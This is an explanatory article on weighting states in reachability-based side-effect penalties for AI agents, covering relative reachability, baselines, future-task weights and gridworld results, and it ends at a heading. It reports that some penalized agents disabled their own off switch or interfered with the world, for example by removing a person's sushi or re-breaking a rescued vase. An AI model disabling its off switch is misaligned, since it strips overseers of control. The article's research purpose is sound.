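# Weighting states in reachability-based side-effect penalties

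## The reachability penalty and the weights inside it

An AI agent that carries out a task usually changes things its designers never mentioned. Researchers in AI safety have proposed discouraging such changes by subtracting a side-effect penalty from the agent's reward. One version takes a set of possible states of the world and adds up the losses for those the agent has made harder or impossible to reach. In its simplest form, this penalty weights all states equally. The attraction of equal weighting is that it requires no information about what people want, but it penalizes the loss of a state nobody would miss as heavily as the loss of one everybody values.

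### Side effects

Victoria Krakovna, a research scientist at DeepMind and first author of the papers behind this penalty, defined a side effect on the podcast AXRP (2021) as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the agent's objective. Her standard example is a robot that has to cross a room with a vase in the middle. Breaking the vase is a side effect because the robot could have walked around it. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, does not count breaking eggs to make an omelette as a side effect, because the robot has to break them.

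A designer who thinks of the vase in advance can subtract reward for breaking it, but cannot do this for side effects they do not foresee. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei and five co-authors, warned that it may not be feasible to identify and penalize every disruption, and suggested a general penalty on changes to the environment instead. It also argued that side effects can be expected to be bad on average because they disturb a status quo that may already reflect human preferences.

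Software agents can now cause such accidents too. Tom's Hardware describes one in *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*, where the lost files included a year of lecture notes. In *Don’t Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), coding agents using a filesystem that let them inspect and reverse their own changes detected and undid hidden destructive side effects in 8 of 11 tasks. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sort the actions of tool-using agents into five classes by how far they can be undone, and cite reachability penalties as a precedent. Their scheme classifies each action separately, whereas a reachability penalty evaluates the state in which the agent has left the world, based on which states can still be reached from it.

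### Reachability

The penalty is defined on a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. The model has a set of states S, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state after the agent acts. A reward function r gives the agent's reward at each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. Most treatments also assume a "noop" action, in which the agent does nothing for a step.

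The reachability of state y from state x, written R(x; y), measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how easily an agent that starts in x could get to y if it did its best. *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines it in two main ways. Let N be the number of steps a policy takes to get from x to y, with N infinite if the policy never reaches y.

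- Undiscounted reachability is the highest probability, over all policies, of ever arriving: R(x; y) = max P(N < ∞). In a deterministic world, where each action has one certain result, this is 1 if the agent can get to y and 0 if it cannot.
- Discounted reachability also takes account of time: R(x; y) = max E[γ^N], where E is the expected value and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a state one step away has reachability 0.9 and a state ten steps away about 0.35. An unreachable state still has 0.

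As γ approaches 1, the discounted measure approaches the undiscounted one. The choice between them matters for damage that the agent can repair. If the robot breaks the vase but could mend it, it can still reach every state with a whole vase, but doing so takes longer. Discounted reachability therefore falls slightly, while undiscounted reachability stays the same. Krakovna and colleagues add a variant for worlds so large that the agent can rarely reach one exact state. This variant gives partial credit for reaching a similar state.

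### The baseline

The penalty measures the loss of reachability relative to a baseline state. If the baseline is the state in which the agent started, which is the obvious choice, the agent is also penalized for changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a person eating sushi near the agent. Once the person has finished, the starting state is out of reach, so an agent penalized for this has a reason to take the sushi away. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, call such behaviour interference and define it as a deviation from the default course for some purpose other than the current task.

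The usual remedy is an inaction baseline, which is the state the world would be in by now if the agent had done nothing. The idea comes from work on low-impact AI by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein. The person would also eat the sushi if the agent did nothing, so the agent is not penalized for letting it happen.

Inaction can also be a poor standard of safety. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that an agent driving on a highway will probably crash if it does nothing. Researchers have disagreed about when the inaction should begin. A stepwise baseline restarts it at each step from the agent's previous state, while an initial baseline runs it from the beginning of the task. In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues recommend the initial baseline, using the example of an agent that opens the front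 door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. Once the agent has opened the door, the stepwise baseline treats the open door as the default, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. In the initial baseline the door stays shut and the vase intact, so the agent benefits from closing the door.

The baseline also determines which states can contribute to the penalty. A state that is unreachable from the baseline adds nothing to the sum, however much anyone values it, because the agent cannot lose access to it.

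### Relative reachability

Write c for the current state and b for the baseline state. Relative reachability is then

d(c; b) = (1/|S|) · Σ_s max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

where |S| is the number of states and the sum runs over every state s in S. Each s in the sum is a reference state, a possible state of the world whose reachability is under comparison. The calculation takes the reachability of s from the baseline, subtracts its reachability from where the agent has actually ended up, and replaces the result with 0 if it is negative. It then averages these losses over all the states. The penalty is 0 if the agent has made nothing harder to reach than it would have been by default, and it can never exceed 1.

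Because of the cut-off at zero, the agent cannot offset a loss with a gain elsewhere. Krakovna and colleagues contrast this with empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future. An agent penalized only for a net fall in empowerment could destroy one object and replace it with another, and its total empowerment might not change. Relative reachability counts the lost states in full and gives no credit for new ones.

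Summing over all states avoids what Krakovna calls a "what the hell effect". If the penalty covered only the loss of the baseline state, an agent whose task required one irreversible action would incur the full penalty for that action, and any further destruction would add nothing to it. When the penalty covers all states, each further irreversible action usually increases it by making more of them unreachable.

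Krakovna and colleagues calculate the penalty for a world with two vases and four states: both vases whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. From the state with both vases whole, all four are reachable. An agent that breaks the first vase can no longer reach the state with both whole or the one with only the second broken. Losing two of the four states gives a penalty of 1/2. If the agent then breaks the second vase, only one state remains reachable and the penalty rises to 3/4. Breaking the second vase therefore still adds to the penalty, but only half as much as breaking the first.

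### A room with six states

A slightly richer example is a room that contains a vase and a canister of poisonous gas. The vase is either intact or broken, and nobody can repair it once it breaks. The canister is sealed, released or safely destroyed. While the canister is sealed, the agent can release the gas or safely destroy the canister, but either change is permanent. The vase's two conditions and the canister's three make six states, ignoring the agent's position in the room.

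At the start the vase is intact and the canister sealed, and the agent can reach all six states. Nothing in the room changes by itself, so the baseline state is the same as the starting state and all six are reachable from there too. Now the agent breaks the vase on its way across the room. With undiscounted reachability the comparison looks like this:

| Reference state | Reachable from the baseline | Reachable after the vase breaks | Loss |
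|---|---|---|---|
| Vase intact, canister sealed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vase intact, gas released | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vase intact, canister destroyed | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Vase broken, canister sealed | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Vase broken, gas released | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Vase broken, canister destroyed | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The agent can no longer reach three of the six states, so the penalty is 3/6 = 0.5. One of the three is a room full of poisonous gas with an intact vase, and losing that state adds as much to the penalty as losing the room in its original condition.

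The discounted version gives a slightly smaller penalty. Suppose breaking the vase, releasing the gas and destroying the canister take one step each. From the baseline, the original condition is zero steps away and has reachability 1, while each of the other two states with an intact vase is one step away and has reachability γ. All three values fall to 0 when the vase breaks. The states with a broken vase become one step closer, but the cut-off sets those gains to zero. The penalty is therefore (1 + 2γ)/6, which is about 0.47 for γ = 0.9 and approaches 0.5 as γ approaches 1.

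The penalty also depends on the baseline. If a faulty valve were going to release the gas whatever the agent did, only two states would be reachable by default once the gas was out, one with the vase intact and one with it broken. An agent that broke the vase would then lose access to one of the six states, and the penalty would be about 0.17 instead of 0.5.

### Weights

The factor 1/|S| is one choice among many. With a separate weight w_s for each reference state, the formula becomes

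d(c; b) = Σ_s w_s · max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

and equal weights are the case in which w_s = 1/|S| for every s. Krakovna and colleagues raised the possibility themselves in the closing section of the 2018 paper. In practice, they wrote, "we often value the reachability of some states much more than others", and they suggested adding a weight for each state and learning the weights from human feedback. In the 2020 paper the corresponding numbers are the chances that the agent will later receive each possible task.

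Reachability penalties weight states even when they have no explicit weights. If an agent is penalized only for losing the ability to return to its starting state, the starting state has weight 1 in the weighted sum and every other state has weight 0. Relative reachability weights all states equally, which is also a choice of weights, though a less extreme one.

Lindner and colleagues set out a more general form that covers several penalties at once:

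d(c; b) = Σ_x w_x · f(V_x(b) − V_x(c))

Here x is a source of value, V_x(c) is how good the current state is according to that source, w_x is the source's weight, and f converts a difference into a penalty. The penalty is relative reachability when each source of value is the goal of reaching one particular state, so that V_x is the reachability of that state, and f replaces negative numbers with zero. Other choices of V_x and f give attainable utility preservation, a related penalty that compares how well the agent could pursue various goals. Someone has to assign a weight to each source of value, whatever the sources are.

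### Weights and penalty strength

The agent does not act on the penalty alone. At each time step it receives

r − β·d

where r is the reward for the task and β, the penalty strength, sets how much the whole penalty matters compared with the task. Other authors write λ for the same quantity. It is easy to confuse β with the weights, since raising either can make the agent more careful about a vase.

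In the room example, suppose the weights are equal and reachability is undiscounted. The direct route breaks the vase and leaves the agent in the room for four time steps afterwards. The penalty is 0.5β for each of those steps, or 2β in total. Walking around the vase takes two extra steps, each of which reduces the reward by 1, so the agent walks around if β is greater than 1. Now suppose the weight of each state with an intact vase rises from 1/6 to 1/4, and the weights of the other three fall to 1/12 so that the total stays at 1. The penalty for a broken vase is then 0.75β per step, and the agent walks around if β is greater than about 0.67. Someone who saw only this decision couldn't tell whether the designer had changed the weights or β.

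The difference appears once the agent can do more than one kind of damage. In the two-vase world, equal weights give the same penalty for breaking either vase first, whatever the value of β. Suppose the first vase is an heirloom and the second came from a supermarket. The designer could give a weight of 0.4 to the state in which only the supermarket vase is broken, 0.1 to the state in which only the heirloom is broken, and 0.25 to each of the other two states. Breaking the heirloom first now gives a penalty of 0.65, and breaking the supermarket vase first gives 0.35. Doubling β doubles both penalties but doesn't change the ratio between them.

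Multiplying every weight by 10 has the same effect as multiplying β by 10, so only changes to the ratios between weights have effects that changing β can't reproduce. Krakovna and colleagues first wrote relative reachability as a plain sum, without dividing by the number of states. This makes little difference, because in any given world the division only rescales the penalty, and adjusting β can offset that.

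Designers usually find β by trial. On AXRP, Krakovna described the default procedure as starting with a value so high that the agent does nothing, then lowering it until the agent starts to act. Designers hope that some range of values will let the agent do its task and still avoid side effects. Krakovna called the method ad hoc because a designer who lowers β too much at a time can skip that range.

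In some cases no such range exists. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is rewarded for production and penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Some reactions give off harmless oxygen and others give off poison, but the penalty treats a kilogram of either alike. The plant stands idle when the penalty strength is high, and when it is lower the plant runs but may well choose a reaction that yields a small amount of mostly toxic waste over one that yields a larger amount of oxygen. Their penalty measures mass rather than reachability, but β has the same limitation because it multiplies the entire sum and cannot change the weight of one part relative to another.

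## Weights as the chances of later tasks

The early work on relative reachability offered no principle for choosing the weights. Krakovna and colleagues found one in 2020 by asking why side effects matter. They argued that people may want the agent to do other things later in the same environment, and a broken vase cannot hold flowers for a dinner party. On AXRP, Krakovna added that breaking the vase would not matter in a "throwaway environment", which nobody will use again once the agent has crossed the room. If this is right, the weight of a state should depend on how likely someone is to ask the agent to bring it about.

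### A bonus for later tasks

In the model, the agent has a current task and a later one that it does not yet know. The world does not reset between them, so the later task starts from the state the agent left behind. Each possible later task is to reach one goal state g, with a reward of 1 on arrival and 0 everywhere else. The future task distribution F assigns each goal g a probability F(g).

In the simplest version, the agent receives a bonus on top of its task reward:

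β · D · Σ_g F(g) · R(c; g)

Here R(c; g) is the discounted reachability of g from the current state c, which is also the value of the later task to an agent that pursues it optimally. D is 1 once the current task has ended and 1 − γ before then. Krakovna and colleagues interpret the discount factor γ as the chance that the current task continues for another step, so 1 − γ is the chance that it ends and the later task begins.

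All these later tasks are simple, and reviewers of the paper asked about more complex ones. Krakovna and colleagues argue that complex tasks often break down into simple ones. For example, an agent that has kept two vases whole can also do a task that involves both. The simple tasks cannot represent one request mattering more than another, since each is worth exactly 1. To include importance, a designer has to put it into F by multiplying each goal's probability by its value and rescaling the results to sum to 1. On AXRP, Krakovna suggested higher weights for tasks that are more likely and for those that are more important to people.

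### The reference agent

The simple bonus encourages interference. Krakovna and colleagues show this in a world with two states, x0 and x1. The world starts in x0 and by default moves to x1, from which it cannot return. The agent can interfere by staying in x0, which keeps both states reachable. Even with no task to do, it gains by staying whenever F(x0) is greater than (1 − γ) · F(x1). With γ = 0.99, it has no reason to interfere only if x1 is at least 100 times as likely a goal as x0, so adjusting F is not a practical way to remove this incentive.

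Their remedy is to compare the agent with a reference agent that starts from the baseline state. The calculation runs as follows:

1. The agent has worked on its task for T steps and is in state c. The algorithm follows the default course from the start for the same number of steps, which gives the baseline state b.
2. It draws a goal g from F.
3. It runs two hypothetical agents towards g, one from c and one from b. Both follow the best policy for reaching g.
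4. If one of them arrives first, it waits for the other.
5. If both have arrived after t steps, the bonus for this goal is γ^t. If either never arrives, the bonus is 0.
6. The algorithm repeats this for more goals, averages the results and multiplies the average by β · D.

In the sushi example, the reference agent starts in a world where the person has already eaten the sushi, so it can't complete any task that needs the sushi. The real agent therefore gains nothing by saving the sushi.

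In a deterministic world, suppose the agent needs n steps to reach g and the reference agent needs n′. The bonus is then γ^max(n, n′). This is the smaller of γ^n and γ^n′, so it equals min(R(c; g), R(b; g)).

Krakovna and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to interfere in deterministic worlds, meaning that an agent with no task cannot earn a larger total bonus than it gets by following the default course. Since max(n, n′) is never less than n′, the bonus for a goal cannot exceed γ^n′, and an agent that follows the default course gets exactly γ^n′ because it is in the baseline state. This holds for each goal separately, so it holds for every choice of F. A designer can therefore change the weights without bringing interference back, as long as none is negative.

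The proof fails when chance plays a part. The two hypothetical runs are then independent, and with γ close to 1 the bonus for a goal is roughly the probability that both succeed. Suppose that after doing nothing, each agent would reach a particular goal half the time. Both then succeed with probability 0.25. If the real agent first makes its own success certain, the probability that both succeed rises to 0.5, so the agent has a reason to depart from the default even when it has no task.

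Krakovna and colleagues also give the example of a person who walks into the room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent should not interfere when this happens, and it should not break the vase in the other 90% of cases. An average over all the cases cannot express both requirements. They suggest comparing the agent with the baseline under the same random events, which is possible in a simulator but has no clear equivalent outside one.

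### From chances to weights

For any two numbers x and y, min(x, y) = y − max(y − x, 0). With x = R(c; g) and y = R(b; g), averaging over the goals in F gives

E_F[min(R(c; g), R(b; g))] = E_F[R(b; g)] − E_F[max(R(b; g) − R(c; g), 0)]

Written out as a sum, the last term is

Σ_g F(g) · max(R(b; g) − R(c; g), 0)

which is relative reachability with the weight w_g = F(g). The other term, E_F[R(b; g)], depends only on the baseline state. If the baseline is inaction from the beginning of the task, nothing the agent does can change that term, so the agent maximizes its bonus by minimizing the weighted penalty.

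This step does not work with a stepwise baseline, which restarts from the agent's previous state. The agent's earlier actions affect b, so the agent can raise E_F[R(b; g)] by taking the sushi off the belt early, so that later baseline states still contain the sushi.

The two methods also differ in when they apply the penalty. Relative reachability applies β·d at every step, so the total penalty for the same damage grows the longer the agent works, which gives the agent an extra reason to finish quickly. The future task method applies (1 − γ)·β·d at each step before the end of the task and β·d once at the end. For a permanent loss d, the sum of these penalties, discounted back to the moment of the damage, is β·d however long the task lasts. This difference in timing changes how the penalty accumulates but not how it ranks states.

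A uniform F gives all states equal weight, as if every state were equally likely to be the next request. An F that gives the starting state a probability of 1 puts all the weight on that state and produces a reversibility reward, as if the only possible request were to put everything back.

### Unequal chances in the six-state room

Suppose later tasks in the room with the vase and the canister of poisonous gas will probably need the vase. The designer gives each of the three states with an intact vase a probability of 0.3, and divides the remaining 0.1 equally among the three with a broken vase. Breaking the vase makes the intact-vase states unreachable, so with undiscounted reachability the penalty is 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, compared with 0.5 under equal weights.

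| Damage | Penalty with equal weights | Penalty with the new weights |
|---|---|---|
| Break the vase | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Destroy the canister | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Release the gas | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Release the gas after breaking the vase (extra penalty) | 0.33 | 0.07 |

The penalties for destroying the canister and releasing the gas from the original state stay the same, because the new weights still treat the canister's three conditions alike. But the order of the penalties has changed, so an agent that had to either break the vase or destroy the canister would break the vase under equal weights and destroy the canister under the new ones. No value of β could produce that reversal.

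The last row shows a disadvantage of concentrating the weights. Once the vase is broken, the states that remain reachable have a total weight of only 0.1, so further damage adds little to the penalty. Releasing the gas at that point adds 0.07 instead of 0.33. This is a milder form of the "what the hell effect", which a reversibility reward produces in full because all its weight is on one state.

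### How much an error in the weights can matter

Nobody will know the chances of later tasks exactly, so it is useful to know how far an error in them can move the penalty. Let w and w′ be two sets of non-negative weights that each sum to 1, and let ℓ_s be the loss of reachability of state s, which lies between 0 and 1. Replacing w by w′ changes the penalty by

Σ_s (w′_s − w_s) · ℓ_s

Some states gain weight and others lose it. Because both sets sum to 1, the total gain equals the total loss, and each is half of Σ_s |w_s − w′_s|. The penalty rises most if the agent has completely lost every state that gained weight and none of those that lost weight. It falls most in the opposite case. Therefore

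|d_w − d_w′| ≤ ½ · Σ_s |w_s − w′_s|

The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two sets of weights. Shantanam (2010), in lecture notes from Dana Randall's course, proves that this distance is also the largest difference between the probabilities two distributions give to the same event. In the undiscounted deterministic case, the event with the largest difference is that the later task is to reach one of the lost states.

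The bound equals the amount of weight moved between states. In the six-state room, the change from equal weights shifted 0.4 of weight from the states with a broken vase to those with an intact one. The penalty for breaking the vase rose by exactly 0.4, so no tighter bound holds in general. The penalty for destroying the canister did not change.

When an agent compares the penalties for two kinds of damage, an error in the weights can raise one and lower the other, so the difference between them can change by up to twice the bound for a single penalty. If a designer has misplaced 2% of the weight, the agent will still rank two outcomes correctly when their penalties differ by more than 0.04. This is reassuring for large losses, but the same error could remove a penalty of 0.01 completely or triple it.

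### Experiments in gridworlds

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds, small simulated worlds in which an agent moves from square to square. The agent could move in four directions or do nothing, and it received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal.

- In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path, and the agent can walk around it.
- In Box, a box blocks the way. The shortest path pushes it into a corner, where it stays for good, while a slightly longer one pushes it to the side.
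- In Sushi, a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a person who will eat it. The agent can leave it alone or take a longer path that moves it off the belt.
- In Soko-coin, based on the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent collects two or three coins among as many boxes. It can save time by pushing boxes into positions from which it can't recover them.

The agents learned by Q-learning, which estimates from experience how good each action is in each state. Krakovna and colleagues compared agents with no auxiliary reward, a reversibility reward, and the future task reward with and without the reference agent. They tested an exact version of the future task reward and an approximate one, in which a small neural network estimated how reachable each goal was. For each agent, they tried values of β from 0.3 to 1,000 and kept the highest that still let it earn the full task reward, or at least 90% of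 it in the approximate version.

The agents trained for 50,000 episodes in most of the worlds. In Soko-coin, the exact agents trained for 1 million episodes and the approximate ones for 100,000. The table gives the average number of interference behaviours (in Sushi) or side effects (in the other worlds) per episode over the last 1,000 episodes. The averages cover 10 runs of each exact agent and 50 of each approximate one.

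| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, no reference agent, exact | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, reference agent, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Future tasks, no reference agent, approximate | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future tasks, reference agent, approximate | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

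The exact version with the reference agent avoided every side effect and never interfered, but it ran out of memory in the world with three boxes. In that world, the approximate version caused about a third as many side effects as an agent with no auxiliary reward. The reference agent made a difference only in Sushi, the one world where something changes without the agent's involvement.

The reversibility agent failed in Box because it ends up on the other side of the box whichever way it pushes. It can't return to the starting state, so it has no reason to prefer the recoverable position. In Soko-coin, collecting a coin also prevents a return to the starting state, with the same effect. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) reported consistent results from earlier experiments in the Box world. On a scale where 0 means a box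 in the corner and 1 means the best possible behaviour, a penalty only for losing access to the baseline state scored 0, and relative reachability scored close to 1.

These results are good evidence against putting all the weight on one state. They provide little evidence on whether equal weights are better than a well-informed forecast, because none of the experiments tested such a forecast. Many choices of F would also have penalized pushing a box into a corner in these worlds, because a box stuck there rules out every state in which it is anywhere else. And because the experimenters raised β as far as the task allowed, even a small weight on the right states might have been enough to prevent the side effect.

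### Weights that come from sampling

The agents in these experiments estimated the bonus from a sample of 10 goals instead of summing over all states. In the approximate version, the goals came from a store of 100 states that the agent had visited. Whenever the agent met a state outside the store, that state had a 1% chance of replacing a randomly chosen state in it.

A random sample from all the states would only add noise. If the true penalty were 0.5, an estimate from 10 goals would typically be off by about 0.16, and such errors average out over many steps. The store has a more lasting effect because it leaves out every state the agent has never visited, which gives those states a weight of zero.

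In a world of 1,000 states, equal weights would put 0.9 of the total weight on the 900 states that aren't stored. Giving the 100 stored states a weight of 1/100 each moves that 0.9 onto them. In the worst case, the agent could then lose access to all 900 other states with no penalty, instead of the penalty of 0.9 it would get under equal weights.

The more often the agent visits a state, the more likely that state is to be in the store. The replacement rule implies that a state the agent meets once for every 100 encounters with states outside the store will be in the store roughly half the time, while a state it meets a tenth as often will be there only about 9% of the time. In the experiments, the agents also explored less as training went on, so additions to the store came increasingly from their usual routes. An agent that usually broke a vase early in each episode would fill much of its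 store with states in which the vase is broken, which would lower the penalty for breaking it.

The 2018 experiments had a similar bias, although they did not use a store. Krakovna and colleagues started with a table that marked every state as unreachable from every other, and updated it as the agent moved around. Until the agent had visited a state, losing access to it could not add to the penalty. For larger worlds, they proposed summing over a set of representative states, and whoever chooses that set also chooses weights.

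A reviewer of the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues objected that a robot in a museum would need a separate future task for every statue. This is less of a problem if each goal is a complete state, because a complete state specifies the condition of every statue. If each statue is either standing or permanently broken, a given statue is standing in half of all states, so the chance that none of 10 goals drawn uniformly from those states requires it to be standing is about one in a thousand. The objection is stronger when F covers only a short list of tasks someone has thought of.

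### Other sources for F

In some workplaces, the chances of later tasks are known. *Anticipatory Planning* (2023) describes a robot that moves blocks between coloured regions and receives its tasks one at a time from a fixed set. A planner that considers only the current task puts a white block in the blue region, and the robot has to move it again when the next task needs that space. The anticipatory planner estimates the expected effort of later tasks and puts the block out of the way at once, which takes slightly more effort at first.

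*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) keeps the probabilities but replaces the goals with value functions, to account for how well other agents will be able to pursue their aims after the first agent has finished. Each value function V gives the value of every state from some agent's point of view and is assigned a probability P(V). One of the paper's bonuses is Σ_V P(V) · min(V(c), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state. It has the same form as the future task bonus, with P in place of F and the starting state as the baseline.

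They also try a bonus based on whichever value function with a probability above zero gives the current state the lowest value. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024) includes the same option. This option doesn't need accurate probabilities, since a value function with a probability of 1% counts as much as one with a probability of 90%, but the designer still has to decide which value functions are possible.

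Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, analyse an agent that learns its true objective only after a delay. Until then it knows only a probability distribution over possible objectives. If it has the same chance p of learning the objective at each step, its best course is to maximize

(1 − p) · (average immediate reward) + p · (average value of the best it could do later)

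where both averages are over the possible objectives. They describe the future task method as approximately the special case in which each objective rewards a single state and all are equally likely. Their formula has no cut-off at zero, so an agent that follows it can offset a lost option with a new one. The wish to complete later tasks therefore explains the weights in relative reachability, but the cut-off has to come from the separate requirement that the agent should not interfere.

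Turner and colleagues also tested an agent whose later tasks were random. The agent used attainable utility preservation with 20 random auxiliary reward functions, and they switched it to a new objective after 10 steps. Over 1,000 random objectives, it scored higher than an agent without the penalty 78% of the time in a world where the agent could push a crate into a corner. It scored higher only 49% of the time in a world where the agent could bump into a walking person, and they could not explain the difference. Even when the forecast matches the later tasks exactly, the penalized agent may not do better on most of them.

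They note that the distribution over objectives is hard to specify, and they consider existing side-effect penalties fairly insensitive to it. Krakovna and colleagues treat the choice of F as an open question, and at the end of the 2020 paper they suggest learning F from human feedback.

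## The case for counting every state equally

The argument for equal weights is based on the designer's limited knowledge, and doesn't assume that all states are equally valuable. If nobody can say in advance which states people will need, a count of the states that an agent has made unreachable may be the best measure available, and it may still be accurate enough to prevent many accidents.

### The argument from ignorance

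The argument has four premises:

1. Designers cannot list in advance every side effect they would want the agent to avoid.
2. Marking which features of the world matter, or asking people, takes more and more effort as environments become larger and more varied.
3. Someone with no information about what people will need later has no reason to give one state more weight than another.
4. A harmful act usually makes many states unreachable at once, so even a crude count will rise noticeably.

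Listing side effects can be easier than it seems, because a list needs one entry for each thing the agent might damage, not one for each state. A curator could write one for a small museum. Krakovna and colleagues accept that penalizing disruptions one by one, with some trial and error, can be enough for an agent that works in a narrow set of environments. But they think this approach is unlikely to scale to more complex and diverse environments because it often takes a lot of human input.

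Krakovna and colleagues had similar doubts about other ways of using human knowledge. Explicit constraints and safe regions tend to apply to only one task. Some methods ask a supervisor which features of the world the agent may change, but these work only if someone has already described the world in suitable features. An agent could also learn from human oversight, but how well it learned a general rule would depend on how varied the supervised situations were. Krakovna and colleagues expected a built-in penalty to be more robust, and suggested combining it with human oversight to reduce the human input required. They did not measure how much input any of these approaches needs, so the premise about scaling is a prediction.

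The premise about ignorance is a version of the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. If weights are the chances of later tasks, the principle gives each state a weight of 1/|S|. Equal weights also suit a designer who wants to limit the worst error. If the designer chooses weights w but all later tasks turn out to require a single state s, then by the total variation bound the penalty can be wrong by as much as 1 − w_s. This error is largest when s has the smallest weight, and equal weights make the smallest weight as large as possible.

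The guarantee is weak, since the worst error under equal weights is 1 − 1/|S|, which is 0.83 with six states and 0.999 with a thousand. More usefully, equal weights ensure that the agent is always penalized for losing a state. With undiscounted reachability in a deterministic world, the penalty is at least β/|S| per step for each lost state.

However, designers rarely know as little as the premise requires. One of the original arguments for penalizing side effects was that the present state of the world may already reflect human preferences. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to give more weight to states that resemble the present one. The principle of indifference also applies only to a given list of possibilities, so its results depend on how the designer divides the world into states.

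A simple case supports the claim that harmful acts make many states unreachable. Suppose a room contains n intact objects, each of which can break permanently and independently of the others. There are 2^n reachable states. Breaking any one object rules out the half in which it is intact, so the penalty is 0.5 however many objects there are. With 11 objects, an agent that breaks a vase loses access to 1,024 of 2,048 states, even if the designer never thought of the vase.

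With so many states, random errors in the weights largely cancel. If the true weights were equally likely to be any set of non-negative numbers that sum to 1, the true penalty for breaking the vase would typically differ from 0.5 by only about 0.01. But people's needs do not vary at random from state to state. Someone who needs the vase needs it whatever the condition of the other ten objects. If 99% of later tasks required an intact vase, the true penalty would be 0.99, about twice the 0.5 that equal counting gives, and a higher β could make up the difference. The error is more serious for an object nobody will ever care about, because equal counting still gives 0.5 when the true penalty is close to zero.

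As in the two-vase world, each further breakage adds half as much to the penalty as the one before. If the task requires the agent to break 10 of the 11 objects, breaking the last one adds about 0.0005, roughly a thousandth of what breaking it first would have added. An agent clearing a derelict house could therefore destroy the one thing worth saving for almost no extra penalty.

### Independence from human values

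In 2018 Alexander Turner listed requirements for impact measures, which measure how much an agent changes the world. Relative reachability is one such measure. Turner required an impact measure to be value-agnostic, meaning that an agent could calculate it without knowing complicated facts about human goals. His example was the proportion of initially accessible states that are still accessible, which amounts to weighting states equally and using the starting state as the baseline. He contrasted it with a neural network that compares two states and outputs how much "bad change" has occurred.

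Turner gave two reasons for counting every state equally. First, designers want an impact measure in case they fail to teach the agent human values, and a measure that relies on the same teaching may fail at the same time. For example, if the reward and the weights both come from a learned model of human preferences that leaves out the value of an old archive, neither the reward nor the penalty gives the agent any reason to spare the archive. Equal weights would still penalize its loss. Second, a robust measure of bad change would already solve the harder problem of teaching the agent human values, because designers could tell the agent to minimize that measure.

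His argument about shared failure is a good reason to keep some of the penalty independent of learned values, but it doesn't show that all of it should be. If a designer averages equal weights with learned ones, the penalty for destroying the archive is at least half of what equal weights alone would give, however bad the learned weights are.

Equal weighting is also not the only value-agnostic option. A penalty can meet that requirement by putting all its weight on the starting state, weighting states by how often the agent visits them, or using random reward functions instead of states. Turner's list also required a measure to give roughly the same result however the agent represents the world, which a count of states does not do. He later added a note withdrawing his endorsement of grading impact measures by this list, but he did not object to the value-agnostic requirement in particular.

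### The relative reachability experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested equal weights in gridworlds before the experiments with later tasks. They compared three penalties: one for losing access to the baseline state alone, relative reachability with equal weights, and attainable utility preservation. They combined these with three baselines: the starting state, inaction from the beginning, and stepwise inaction. They also varied the discounting and tried versions that penalized gains as well as losses.

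The agents trained for 10,000 episodes. They explored less and less over the first 9,000, and for the last 1,000 they always took the action they had learned to rate highest. The results were averages over 20 training runs, each with a different random seed.

In the Box world, the agent received 50 points for reaching the goal and lost one for each move. With all three baselines, relative reachability came close to the best possible score, while a penalty on the baseline state alone did no better than no penalty.

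Relative reachability failed in some of the other worlds. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the sushi away from the person. In a world where the task was to rescue a vase from a conveyor belt, agents with an inaction baseline and discounted reachability collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt, where it broke as it would have if they had done nothing. In another world, agents with an inaction baseline disabled their own off switch when the penalty counted only losses of reachability, but not when it also counted gains. The successful and unsuccessful versions all weighted states equally, so these failures came from other parts of the design.

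For every penalty, the experimenters tried eight values of β between 0.1 and 300 and kept the one that performed best over the last 100 episodes. They measured performance with a score hidden from the agent, which reflected both whether it completed the task and whether it did so safely. Choosing β this way therefore relied on already being able to recognize the side effect. This helped all the penalties equally, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the results do not show that a designer without such a score could find a suitable value. The 2020 experiments are better evidence on that point because the experimenters chose β using the task reward alone.

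Like the 2020 experiments, these provide little evidence about whether the weights should be equal. The worlds contain little more than an agent and one or a few objects, and the objects are what the agent should not damage. A test of equal weights would need a world in which the agent had to choose between losing many unimportant states and losing a few important ones.

### A theorem about counting options

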